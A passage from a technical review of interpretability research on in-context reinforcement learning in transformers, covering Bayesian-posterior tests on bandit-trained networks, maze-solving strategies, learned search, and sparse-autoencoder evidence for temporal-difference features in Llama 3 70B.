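If payoff probabilities stay fixed, the order of outcomes carries no information about them. Under a uniform prior, an arm that returned 1, 1, 1, 0 and one that returned 0, 1, 1, 1 have the same posterior, with a mean of $(3+1)/(4+2) = 0.667$. A learner that starts with an estimate of 0.5 and moves it halfway towards each new outcome ends at 0.469 for the first arm and 0.906 for the second.

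The other test concerns the network's predictions about the future. Suppose the agent knows that arm A gives a reward 60% of the time, while arm B's reward probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. B is then the better arm with probability 40%, so Thompson sampling picks it 40% of the time. If the agent pulls B once, it expects a reward with probability 50%. A reward would raise the probability of picking B to 64% and a failure would lower it to 16%, so the average is still 40%.

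This is the martingale property. For $m$ further steps that the network itself predicts,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \mid D_n\big] = \pi(a \mid D_n).$$

If a posterior sampler could predict that its probabilities would rise on average, it should have raised them already.

A learner can pass either test and fail the other. The halfway learner fails the order test, but its estimate has the martingale property. Its estimate moves from 0.469 to 0.734 after a reward and to 0.234 otherwise, so if it assigns a probability of 0.469 to a reward, its expected next estimate is still 0.469.

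Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, give an example of the reverse. A model predicts outcomes of 0 or 1. Each of the first two is 0 with probability 1/3, and the third is 0 with probability equal to the average of the first two outcomes. Swapping the first two outcomes doesn't change the model's prediction for the third. But after a first outcome of 1, the model gives the second outcome a 1/3 chance of being 0 and the third a 5/6 chance, averaged over the possible second outcomes.

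### The order test on trained networks

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and a 32-dimensional residual stream, on three kinds of bandit. Two had five arms, one with Gaussian rewards and the other with rewards of 0 or 1 (Bernoulli). The third was a linear bandit with ten arms and two features. They used 80,000 training tasks for each five-armed bandit and 800,000 for the linear bandit.

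Two variants have an extra output for rewards, because a network that predicts only actions can't generate its own futures. DPT′ learns to predict the best action and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling.

For the order test, they changed records in two ways that preserve each arm's number of pulls and total reward. Sorting puts the pulls in ascending order of reward. Replacement, which they used only for Gaussian and linear bandits, swaps each arm's rewards for new numbers with the same average. They tested whether the average change in the action probabilities over 5,000 records was zero. A random shuffle would not have worked, because shuffled records can look just like the originals, so the changes would cancel out.

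The three networks failed all 168 of these tests, on records of 25 to 500 pulls. The networks chose their own actions in half the tests and received ready-made records in the other half. Chen and colleagues tested a definition that allows any prior over the unknown payoffs, so a poorly chosen prior can't explain the failures.

The p-values were often below $10^{-100}$, but with 5,000 records even a slight shift can produce a tiny p-value. A better measure is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the change, taken along the combination of actions where this ratio is largest. The p-values imply these ratios for the ordinary decision-pretrained transformer:

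| Bandit | Sorting | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.32 to 0.51 | 0.46 to more than 0.53 |
| Bernoulli | 0.27 to 0.44 | – |
| Linear | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.22 |

With five arms, the test rejects at any ratio above about 0.04, so the violations are well above the smallest the test can detect, but they are modest compared with the variation between records. The ratios don't give the change in percentage points. If sorting typically moved an arm's probability by 3 points in either direction, a ratio of 0.32 would mean an average shift of about 1 point.

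The altered records are also very unlike those in training. If the arms are chosen at random, the chance that 50 Gaussian rewards arrive in ascending order is about 1 in $3 \times 10^{64}$. The replacement rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for real rewards from an arm. Training puts practically no weight on such records, so a network could be close to the posterior on ordinary records and still fail both tests.

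The failures are more informative about the mechanism. A network that computed each arm's count and total reward, and chose using only those, would pass both tests however strange the record. These networks must also be using something else, as the recurrent agents of Mikulik and colleagues seemed to.

### Making the network ignore order

Chen and colleagues then removed the position information, let every token attend to every other, and averaged the final token vectors, so that sorting the record had no effect. The networks still failed every replacement test in the Gaussian bandits. DPT′ also failed every martingale test. Chen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to order is not the main cause of the violations.

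Averaging the tokens makes order irrelevant, but it doesn't ensure that the network adds up rewards. Suppose the network treats any reward above 1 as 1. Rewards of 0.4 and 1.0 have the same average as rewards of 0.1 and 1.3, but the network would compute 0.7 for the first pair and 0.55 for the second. Real rewards in these bandits rarely go far above 1, so training would do little to correct this error, whereas replacement makes extreme rewards much more common.

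Building in order-invariance may not improve prediction. Mittal and colleagues compared an order-invariant transformer with an ordinary causal one on synthetic regression tasks. The two did about equally well at the lengths used in training. On longer records, the causal transformer did about 10% better, and it needed up to 20% less training.

### The martingale tests

For the martingale tests, Chen and colleagues took one starting record for each bandit and each way of collecting records. They had the network generate 5,000 continuations of each record, each 50 to 450 steps long. DPT′ failed all 80 tests and GDPT failed 78. The two tests GDPT did not fail had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, and both used Bernoulli bandits with starting records that GDPT had collected itself.

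The DPT′ results provide little evidence about whether the network tracks a posterior, because even a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail. Its training labels are rewards from the best action, so it generates a reward for each action it picks as if that action were the best one. In the earlier example, B gives a reward 80% of the time on average in the tasks where it is the better arm. A perfect DPT′ that picked B would therefore generate a reward with probability 80% instead of 50%. After one imagined pull, its average probability of picking B would be 54% instead of 40%.

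GDPT is a fairer test, since it learns from the rewards that followed each action. It predicts rewards with a Gaussian, which can't match rewards of 0 or 1, but it failed in the Gaussian bandits too. In the Bernoulli bandits, the drift was at most about 0.07 standard deviations with 50 starting pulls, but often above 0.5 with 300 or 400. Part of that increase may come from the measure itself, because the probabilities can change only a little after a long record, which makes the standard deviation small.

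GDPT's regret in the Gaussian bandits closely followed that of Thompson sampling, even though its action probabilities differed measurably. This can happen because any competent learner soon puts most of its probability on the best arm of an easy bandit.

### Earlier tests on language models

The martingale test came from work on language models. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4, all now several generations old. The models continued a series of random numbers, with no actions or rewards. The researchers then checked whether the continuations drifted more than a Bayesian model's would.

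Given 50 coin flips, most models passed the test when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 more. On numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a made-up medical task written in words.

Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as the data grew. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

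They concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it will go off track in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. The same caution applies to GDPT, whose continuations were up to 450 steps long.

### Is the posterior still a good approximation?

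Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian, but argue that what matters is how much less accurate this makes their predictions. They measured this as extra log loss per prediction. After 256 coin flips, it was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. If the Bayesian probability is 50%, predicting 58% adds about 0.02 bits of loss.

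They traced the order effects to the information a transformer gets about each token's position. Small transformers trained on coin flips without that information gave the same prediction for every order of the same flips. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B uses the counts a Bayesian would need. When they copied the activations that encode these counts from one prompt into another, the second prompt's prediction moved more than 85% of the way to the first's. Copying random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

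These tests can distinguish Bayesian updating from frequency counting only on short records, because the two methods give nearly identical answers after many flips. After four flips, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions, averaged over different orders, were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequency. After 256 flips, there was no difference.

Networks trained for a single kind of task can do much better. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal and Siddhartha R. (2025) report that small transformers matched exact posteriors to within 0.001 bits on tasks that included ruling out hypotheses and tracking a hidden state that changes over time. The architecture itself therefore probably does not prevent accurate posterior updates.

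I find the approximation argument convincing for prediction but less so for exploration, where small probabilities matter a lot. Suppose Thompson sampling would try a neglected arm 1% of the time and a network tries it 0.1% of the time. The network's extra log loss is only 0.02 bits, the same as Qwen2.5-7B's on coin flips, but the network would take about 1,000 pulls to try the arm instead of 100.

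Even perfect predictions of the next reward aren't enough for good exploration. A fair coin and a coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, are equally likely to land heads on the next toss. But one toss of the second coin shows how every later toss will land, while a toss of the fair coin gives no information about later tosses. Mittal and colleagues trained transformers to predict the rewards of two-armed bandits and used these predictions for Thompson sampling. Regret was up to 60% lower when the agent simulated a long series of rewards for each arm than when it simulated only the next one.

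A better test of the approximation would use short, ordinary records, perhaps ten pulls of five arms, and compare the network's action probabilities directly with the exact posterior. It could also reshuffle the pulls in each record and measure the absolute size of each change in the probabilities, so that changes in opposite directions don't cancel. If reshuffling changed the probabilities no more than retraining the network from a different random seed does, the order effects would be too small to matter for most purposes.

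## Maze-solving transformers that store intermediate results in context tokens

An agent can choose well in a bandit using only counts and averages, but in a maze it must also work out how to return to a reward it has found from other places. Fang and Rajan trained transformers to do this and examined them internally. They concluded that the networks chose actions using partial results stored in the context tokens while processing the context, rather than by following learned values or planning routes when choosing an action.

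### New mazes after one reward

The transformers had three layers and causal attention, so each token could draw only on itself and earlier tokens. They received a record of experience in a maze and a query state, and were trained to predict the optimal action from that state, which served as the label, as in decision pretraining.

Fang and Rajan used five-by-five grid mazes and binary-tree mazes with seven layers. In the trees, corridors keep forking until they reach 64 dead ends. Each tree has 127 states, and the longest route between two dead ends takes 12 moves. In the test mazes, the states had new encodings (the lists of numbers that identify them), so the network could not have memorised their locations.

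After a single reward, the networks' return was close to the maximum and higher than that of the Q-learning baselines. The transformers had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained on many mazes of the same family, while ordinary Q-learning learns each maze from scratch. Like other online TD methods, Q-learning also spreads value back from a reward only gradually.

The shortcut tests are more informative. The network took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance. Replay of recorded transitions can't explain these shortcuts, because they use moves that never appear in the record, and neither TD learning nor a model fitted by counting can predict the result of an untried move. The network must have learned something about how grids are laid out during pretraining. A planner could still explain the results if it used that grid structure to fill in the missing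 moves.

### The evidence against values and route planning

If the network used values to choose its moves, its activations should contain them. In the grid, Fang and Rajan could decode something like a value, but it matched straight-line distance to the goal more closely than it matched the value given the available moves.

Straight-line distance to the goal and value can rank cells differently. A cell two columns and two rows from the goal is 2.8 units away in a straight line but four moves away, while a cell three columns away in the same row is 3 units and three moves away. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, their values are 0.73 and 0.81, so the cell that is closer in a straight line is worth less. A probe that ranks them by straight-line distance is probably reading their positions on a map rather than their values.

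In the tree, the decoded values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward. A three-layer network could spread value about that far if each layer performed one TD sweep, so the result doesn't rule out TD learning close to the goal. But the network also chose well much further away, where the decoded values were unreliable. Either something else guided those choices, or the values were there in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

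Fang and Rajan used attribution to find which tokens influenced each of the network's decisions, and found that it drew mainly on tokens near the query state and near the goal. Removing the states in between did not disrupt its choices. A route planner would need information about those states. If the record shows that A leads to B and B leads to C, for example, a planner that loses B's transition can no longer connect A to C.

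This is good evidence against the model searching the maze step by step when it chooses an action. It is weaker evidence against earlier planning, because tokens near the query or the goal may already hold results computed from the missing states. Fang and Rajan think this is roughly what happens in the tree.

### Grid: find the direction of the goal

For the grid, they propose a strategy with three steps:

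1. While reading the record, the network works out where the states lie relative to one another, which gives it a map. The maps of different mazes line up with each other even though the state encodings differ.
2. At decision time, it uses the positions of the query state and the goal to compute the angle from one to the other.
3. It takes the available move closest to that angle.

Suppose the agent is at column 1, row 1, and the goal is at column 4, row 2. The angle to the goal is 18 degrees above horizontal, so the agent moves right. From the next cell the angle is 27 degrees, and it moves right again. The angle is then 45 degrees, and the agent can reach the goal by moving right then up, or up then right. Either way it takes four moves in total, which is the minimum.

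The network can do this without values or a list of future moves. The strategy also explains the shortcuts, since an angle can point through cells the agent has never crossed, and why the states in between matter so little.

The grid network did equally well when the agent had visited the query state only before finding the reward, which also supports this account. Because attention is causal, the tokens from those visits can't contain information about the reward. The network therefore can't have stored a value or a direction to the goal in them, and must have combined the state's position with the goal's position later.

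Other path-finding transformers use similar geometry. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict shortest paths on graphs of up to ten nodes. The networks learned to place parts of the graph in an abstract space related to its spectral decomposition, a mathematical description of how the graph is connected. From this, the researchers derived an approximate algorithm that finds short paths by greedily choosing the next node in that space.

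In *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (2024), the transformer attended mostly to the current node and the goal, and preferred next nodes whose embeddings were most similar to its representation of the goal. This similarity fell as distance in the graph grew. The transformer had learned an embedding for each node in training, so its map was part of the weights. Fang and Rajan's network had to build its map from the context, which is harder and is what makes it in-context learning.

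Moving towards the goal is always optimal in a grid without internal walls. If a wall stood between the agent and the goal, an agent following this rule could get stuck behind it, while a planner would go around. The detour test described earlier would therefore distinguish the two accounts well, provided that the network had seen walls in training. Otherwise, it could fail simply because it had never needed to handle them.

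### Tree: mark the path to the reward

Straight-line direction is useless in a branching maze, where two neighbouring dead ends may be 12 moves apart. According to Fang and Rajan, the tree network does more of its work in advance:

1. While reading the record, it marks the tokens of states that lie on the path to the reward.
2. At decision time, it looks up the query state in the context and checks for a mark.
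3. If it finds one, it follows the path. If not, it moves to the parent node, the next state towards the root.

We can name each state by the turns that lead to it from the root. If the reward is at LRLLRL, the path consists of the root, L, LR, LRL, LRLL and LRLLR, and the correct move from each is the next letter in LRLLRL. From every other state, the correct move is up. An agent that starts at the dead end RRRRRR moves up six times by default and then follows six marks down to the reward.

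Causal attention lets a token use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the tokens that record the agent's way to its first reward come too early to contain a mark. But an agent can leave a dead end only through the states above it, so it retraces the path as it wanders back towards the root. The tokens from this second passage come after the reward and can be marked.

The tree and grid accounts therefore lead to different predictions about states visited only before the reward. If the record ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, none of the states on the path would have a marked token, so a network that relied entirely on stored marks should fail at the first fork. A network that still chose correctly would have to be working out the path at decision time.

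Storing marks saves computation because every later decision can reuse them. With only three layers, the network can't follow a 12-move route one step per layer, but it can look up a mark at any distance in about one attention step. It is less clear how three layers could mark all six states above a dead end, because passing the mark up one state per layer would not reach them all. The network may use what it has learned about the tree's layout to identify several of these states at once.

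### A closely related circuit

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a similar mechanism in a network trained without rewards. Each prompt listed the edges of a random 16-node binary tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root. The network had to output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

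The first layer copies the start node of each edge into the token for its end node, so that one token holds both. It also copies the goal into the final token. Each later layer finds the edge that leads into the latest node on the list and adds that edge's start node to the list. The network thus moves from the goal towards the root by one level per layer, up to five levels.

To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with the one it produced on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head did only what they proposed, the swap should make no difference. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps. This is stronger evidence than Fang and Rajan's attribution results because it tests the content of a specific intermediate result.

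For longer paths, the network stores pieces of the tree in tokens that it doesn't need for anything else, such as commas, and later joins them to the piece above the goal. A linear probe could read these pieces with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, out of 100) of about 93. Replacing them had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little on five-step paths, and a significant effect on longer ones. When the network can't trace the path, it falls back on favouring children of the current node that aren't dead ends.

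This network closely resembles Fang and Rajan's tree-maze network. It works outward from the goal, stores intermediate results in context tokens, and uses a simple default where those results run out. But its input included the goal and the complete layout, whereas Fang and Rajan's network had to infer both from a record of moves and rewards. The similarity makes their explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm its details.

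Transformers may commonly store a maze's structure in individual tokens. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which maze-trained transformers encoded a whole maze's connections in the activations of single tokens, and some attention heads specialised in neighbouring cells.

### Is a mark a value?

The marking strategy has a lot in common with backward value propagation, although Fang and Rajan see it as different from standard reinforcement learning. A TD learner that replays its record also starts at the reward and passes information to earlier states, and it can do this before it has to choose an action. In the tree, both methods would produce the same behaviour. With one reward and a discount below 1, a state's value rises with every step towards the goal. An agent that always moves to the neighbour with the highest value will therefore go down along the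 path to the goal and up from everywhere else, which is the same behaviour that the marks and the default produce.

A value depends on the reward's size and distance, but a mark only needs to indicate that the state is on the path and which way to go. With one reward per maze, the agent doesn't need the extra information. Suppose instead there were two rewards, one of size 1 four moves away and one of size 2 ten moves away. With a discount of 0.9, they would be worth 0.73 and 0.77 from the starting state. The agent should therefore go to the further one, but plain marks would point towards both.

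A network trained on mazes with a single reward might fail this test only because it never had to compare rewards. A fairer experiment would train a network on mazes with several rewards of different sizes and check whether the marks became graded. If they did, the marks in the original mazes would look like a simplified form of value learning rather than an alternative to it.

Researchers have asked similar questions about recurrent networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. These networks receive the whole board as input, so they don't have to learn its layout from rewards in context. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that such a network stores its planned route as directions attached to squares. A high activation in a "right" channel at some square means the network will push a box right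 from there. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and remove it.

The researchers tested the channels by clearing the channels' stored information from earlier steps. Clearing all 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by about 58%. Clearing the 37 other channels cut it by about 11%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41%. Editing the box and agent channels made the network take a different action in 88% of cases.

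Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to Q-values because they carry information about good and bad outcomes along a path and help the network choose between paths. But the activations don't shrink with distance, even though each step reduces the reward. The network usually prefers the shorter path because that path connects to its target sooner. The researchers used this dependence on timing to make the network take the longer of two paths. So a network can spread information outward from a goal and act on it without computing discounted reward, as Fang and Rajan claim about the tree.

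Whether the maze networks plan depends on the definition of planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They argue that a Sokoban network meets all three conditions. Their evidence includes that the network drops a seemingly good route when it turns out to be blocked, and that changing the network's internal plan changes its behaviour.

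By this definition, the grid strategy isn't planning, because it produces only the next move. The tree strategy is a borderline case. Its marks together form a route and influence the agent's actions, but a tree has only one direct route between any two states, so the network has no alternatives to evaluate. Testing whether it could choose among several routes would require a maze with loops.

### Searching before the first reward

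Fang and Rajan's strategies start after the record contains a reward. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how a transformer first finds the goal. Their agent starts at the root of a hidden tree in which every fork has $k$ branches. It sees only the node it is on and whether that node is a fork, a dead end or the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and an illegal move, such as trying the same branch twice, ends the episode.

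The network learns depth-first search, which explores one branch completely before backing out and trying another. One attention head looks up earlier visits to the current node and lowers the scores of the branches already tried there. The other head uses the labels to favour going up at a wrong dead end and down at a fork.

Suppose there are three branches. At a fork, the label head adds 2 to the score of each branch and −6 to the score for going up. The memory head has a total penalty of 60, which it divides equally among the branches already tried. The scores are then:

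| Branches tried | Each tried branch | Each untried branch | Going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | −6 |
| 1 | −58 | 2 | −6 |
| 2 | −28 | 2 | −6 |
| 3 | −18 | – | −6 |

The agent picks an untried branch at random while any remain. When none are left, going up has the highest score, even though the label head still lowers that score.

Yang and colleagues proved that training on the final reward alone, without examples of good search, produces this behaviour. Training starts with trees of depth one, where the only fork is the root. The agent can't go up from the root, so the network learns to return from dead ends but not to abandon a fork whose branches have all failed. In a deeper tree, it succeeds only if it happens to enter the right branch at every fork before the last, so its success rate falls roughly by a factor of $k$, the number of branches at each fork, with each extra level.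 After further training on trees of depth two, it can search much deeper trees almost perfectly. Simulations with three branches at each fork, tested to a depth of four, agreed with the theory.

However, the researchers built in the division of labour by fixing most of the attention weights at zero, so that one head could output only past actions and the other only labels. Training only had to find how each head should use its information. Their network also has only one round of attention, so it reads the raw record at every step and can't store intermediate results in earlier tokens as a deeper network can.

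When some branches were more likely to contain the goal, training with a discount taught the network to try those first. The network stores this preference in its weights and its memory of failed branches in the context. This search mechanism and the tree network's marks together give a plausible account of how a complete agent could search, find a reward and return to it, but nobody has yet found both mechanisms in the same network.

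### What the labels reward

Optimal-action labels may have encouraged the strategies that Fang and Rajan found. In the seven-layer tree, at most six states lie above the goal, so moving to the parent is correct in at least 120 of the 126 other states, or 95%. A network trained to predict these labels will quickly learn to move up by default, and then needs only to recognise the few exceptions. Those exceptions affect the return much more than the label accuracy, since an agent that always moved up would rarely reach the reward. The high return is therefore good evidence that the network handles them, but it could do so without any general method of learning from reward.

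Baumgartner (2025) compared kinds of training more directly in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, using GPT-2 models on grids. A model trained to predict random walks developed a map-like coordinate system. By its middle layers, it no longer relied on the earlier direction tokens, which suggests it had already combined them into a position. Models trained to produce shortest paths relied more on task-specific heuristics.

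Fang and Rajan's grid network doesn't fit this division neatly, because it learned a map from optimal-action labels. One likely reason is that its state encodings were new in every maze. It couldn't associate particular encodings with particular moves, so it had to infer the layout to predict the label. Task variety may therefore matter as much as the kind of label, as it did for the TD weights on Boyan's chain.

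Transformers trained on goal-directed behaviour can also learn to represent subgoals that the training data does not label. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a six-layer transformer learned to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of unlabelled subgoals in a gridworld. Linear probes could partly decode the subgoals, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. This does not show whether the network used the subgoals to predict actions.

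Researchers could separate the effect of the labels from that of the mazes by training Fang and Rajan's architecture on the same trees with reward alone. If the marks appeared again, the tree structure would be the better explanation for them, but if graded values appeared instead, the labels would have been responsible for the marks. Adding loops and rewards of different sizes would make the mazes harder to solve with a default and a few marks, and would show whether a network that can take these shortcuts still learns values when the task requires them.

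## Temporal-difference signals inside a pretrained language model

The networks in the previous sections trained on one family of tasks and learned little else. A large language model learns from text, and any method it has for learning from rewards is mixed in with everything else it does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) searched for TD errors in Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B. They concluded that the model runs TD learning in context, although it was pretrained only to predict the next token.

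### From 8,192 numbers to one feature

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and its residual stream holds 8,192 numbers at each token. A single number can help represent many unrelated things, so Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to re-express the stream as a few active features. They trained a separate SAE for each layer in each task. In two of the three tasks, each SAE had 16,384 features, but at most a few dozen ever varied.

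They then went through these steps:

1. Run a Q-learning agent on the same record that Llama reads, and note its Q-values and TD errors at every step.
2. Correlate every SAE feature with these quantities and pick the best match for the TD error.
3. Set that feature to zero, rebuild the residual stream from the remaining features, and let Llama continue from there.
4. Do the same with the feature that correlates least with the TD error, as a control.

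The control is necessary because an SAE never reconstructs the residual stream perfectly. Both lesions include that reconstruction error, so it can't explain a difference between them.

The Q-learner uses a discount of 0.99. Suppose all estimates start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent earns 8 points for choosing right at an apple. The TD error is 8, and the estimate for that action rises to 0.8. The next time the agent makes the move that leads to the apple, it earns nothing, but the TD error is $0.99 \times 0.8 \approx 0.79$. A signal that only compared rewards with expected rewards would stay at zero here, so events like this can identify a TD error.

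Demircan and colleagues averaged the error over past transitions instead of using single-step errors, because a transformer can draw on its whole context. In the first task they averaged over the last four transitions, because that fitted Llama's choices and features well. In the other two tasks they averaged over the entire record.

### A two-step game

In the first task, a simplified two-step task, Llama picks left or right, which leads to an apple or an orange, and then picks left or right again to earn points. The first pick earns no points, and every outcome is deterministic. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. It often found the best sequence, but the 8-billion-parameter version stayed at about chance.

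Q-learning predicted Llama's choices with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729, compared with 2,864 for a reward-only version with the discount set to zero (lower is better). The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.001$) but small. Llama made 4,600 choices of its own, so Q-learning gave a typical choice only about 3% more probability than the reward-only model did, for example 62% instead of 60%.

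The reward-only model predicts no preference between the options for the first pick, since neither earns points. Its poorer fit therefore indicates that Llama's first picks depended on the points that came later. A Monte Carlo learner that credits both picks in an episode with the episode's points would show the same dependence, and so would a planner. Because the transitions are deterministic, the task also lacks the rare transitions that researchers use, with the caveats described earlier, to tell planners from model-free learners.

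A reviewer suggested another alternative, a "look-up" rule that favours the action Llama took in the same state during its best episode so far. Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than this rule too.

The feature that best matched the TD error was in layer 34. Its correlation with the error was 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the error's variance. Demircan and colleagues also ran versions in which the rewards or the transitions changed halfway through. In the runs they plotted, the feature jumped at the same surprising events as the TD error.

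The correlation is too large to come only from picking the best of more than a million features. With thousands of independent observations, the best match from pure noise would be well below 0.1. A more serious problem is that many quantities in this game rise and fall together. An unexpectedly high score produces a positive TD error, but it is also a large number, a recent change and a reason to repeat the last choice. The feature that best matches the TD error may therefore be better described as representing one of these instead.

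Setting this one feature to zero lowered Llama's returns and made its choices less like those of a Q-learner. The control lesion did not reduce this resemblance. This is good evidence that Llama uses the feature, but the control could have been stricter. A feature that barely correlates with the TD error may also be rarely active, in which case removing it would change little. A better control would be a feature that is as active as the original one but unrelated to the TD error.

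Demircan and colleagues multiplied the feature by −10 and found that later features correlated less with both Q-values and TD errors. A change that large could disrupt later layers whatever the feature represents. A stricter test would remove the feature and check whether Llama's value estimates stop changing.

### Predicting another learner's moves

In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 Q-learning agents from their histories. Each agent moved through a five-by-five grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Reaching the goal gave +1 and every other step gave −1. Llama's predictions improved with more history, and they were better with the true rewards than with rewards set randomly to +1 or −1.

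But rewards contributed little to the improvement. When Demircan and colleagues removed them from the text, the probability Llama assigned to the correct move fell by only a few percentage points, and only in the later part of the record. As an agent learns, it repeats nearly the same route in every episode, so Llama can predict its moves largely by copying.

The features matched the TD error more closely here, with correlations of at least 0.75 in some later layers. When Demircan and colleagues removed four such features from four layers at once, Llama's predictions became much worse. Removing four control features had very little effect.

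The averaging makes these high correlations hard to interpret. If the agent's estimates start at zero, nearly every early step has a TD error close to −1. The errors are close to zero once the agent has learned the route, so the averaged error climbs slowly towards zero over the record. Any feature that changes steadily as the text gets longer, or as the route becomes more repetitive, would correlate with the averaged error. The agent trained on random rewards doesn't control for this, because its rewards average about zero and its errors would lack most of the climb. Comparing different runs at the same step would remove the shared trend.

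The Q-values raise a similar problem, because a feature for distance to the goal would look like a feature for value. With these rewards, the true values of cells one, two, three and four steps from the goal are 1, −0.01, −1.01 and −2.00, a drop of almost exactly 1 per step.

To make copying harder, Demircan and colleagues used a seven-by-seven grid and changed the starting cell in every episode. Llama still learned to predict the moves, while the look-up rule stayed near chance. Llama also predicted well from cells that the agent had previously only passed through. This rules out the look-up rule. But the text gives the agent's coordinates, so Llama could have learned where the goal is and predicted moves toward it. Fang and Rajan's grid network seems to use a similar strategy.

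### Expected visits in place of rewards

The third task has no rewards. Llama reads a random walk over 15 words and predicts the next word. The words form three communities of five, with dense connections inside each community and a few links between them. Every word has four neighbours, so even perfect knowledge of the graph gives an accuracy of 25%. Llama came close to this maximum after about 100 steps and averaged 24.3%.

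TD learning can still apply here, because it can learn to predict visits as well as rewards. In symbols, the successor representation's table of expected visits is

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(S_t = s') \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\Big].$$

Suppose a process always moves from A to B to C and back to A, with a discount of 0.5. The row for A is 1.14 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.29 for C. If leaving C earns 1 and the other moves earn nothing, multiplying the row by the rewards gives A a value of 0.29. Moving the reward to B raises A's value to 0.57.

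The table's TD update replaces the reward with a marker $\mathbf{1}_{s_t}$, which is 1 for the present state and 0 for every other state:

$$M(s_t,\cdot) \leftarrow M(s_t,\cdot) + \alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s_t} + \gamma M(s_{t+1},\cdot) - M(s_t,\cdot)\big].$$

Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with this table and with a transition matrix that a second learner estimated by counting moves. The best correlations were 0.62 for the successor representation and 0.49 for the transition matrix. The successor representation also matched better in a separate analysis of entire activation patterns, so picking the best features doesn't explain the ranking.

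They take this result as support for TD learning over counting. But the two tables also differ in how far ahead they look, since the transition matrix covers only one step. A learner that counts transitions can compute the successor representation as well, because

$$M = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots,$$

where $P$ is the transition matrix. The correlations suggest that Llama represents more than the next step, but not how it learned to do so.

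The errors seem to separate the two learners more clearly. Features correlated at up to 0.60 with the TD errors, but only 0.18 with the counting learner's surprise at each move. However, the TD errors were averaged over the whole walk, and the surprise signal apparently was not. Averaging also removes most of what makes the TD errors distinctive. Each next word becomes the current word one step later, so the terms $\gamma M(s_{t+1},\cdot)$ and $-M(s_t,\cdot)$ almost cancel over a long walk. If the calculation followed the paper's appendix, the remainder for each word is close to the fraction of the walk spent on that word, which a simple word counter would match.

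The lesion removed the best TD feature, in layer 64, and accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. Guessing among the 15 words would give 6.7%, so Llama lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing. Demircan and colleagues report no control lesion for this task, and some of the loss may come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. That SAE had 8,192 features, more than the 8,020 observations in the 20 walks they describe.

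After the lesion, features in later layers soon correlated with the TD error again, while their correlation with the successor representation stayed lower. This is odd if Llama computes TD errors from the successor representation, because damaging the representation should also distort the errors. Later layers may have recovered the errors in another way, or the features that correlate with the TD error may track something simpler, such as word counts, which any layer could recover from the context.

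### Geometry from mixing neighbours

Other researchers have found graph-like activations in language models and explained them without TD learning. In *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks over 16 unrelated words arranged in a four-by-four grid. After enough steps, a two-dimensional plot of the average activation for each word looked like the grid.

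They measured this with Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

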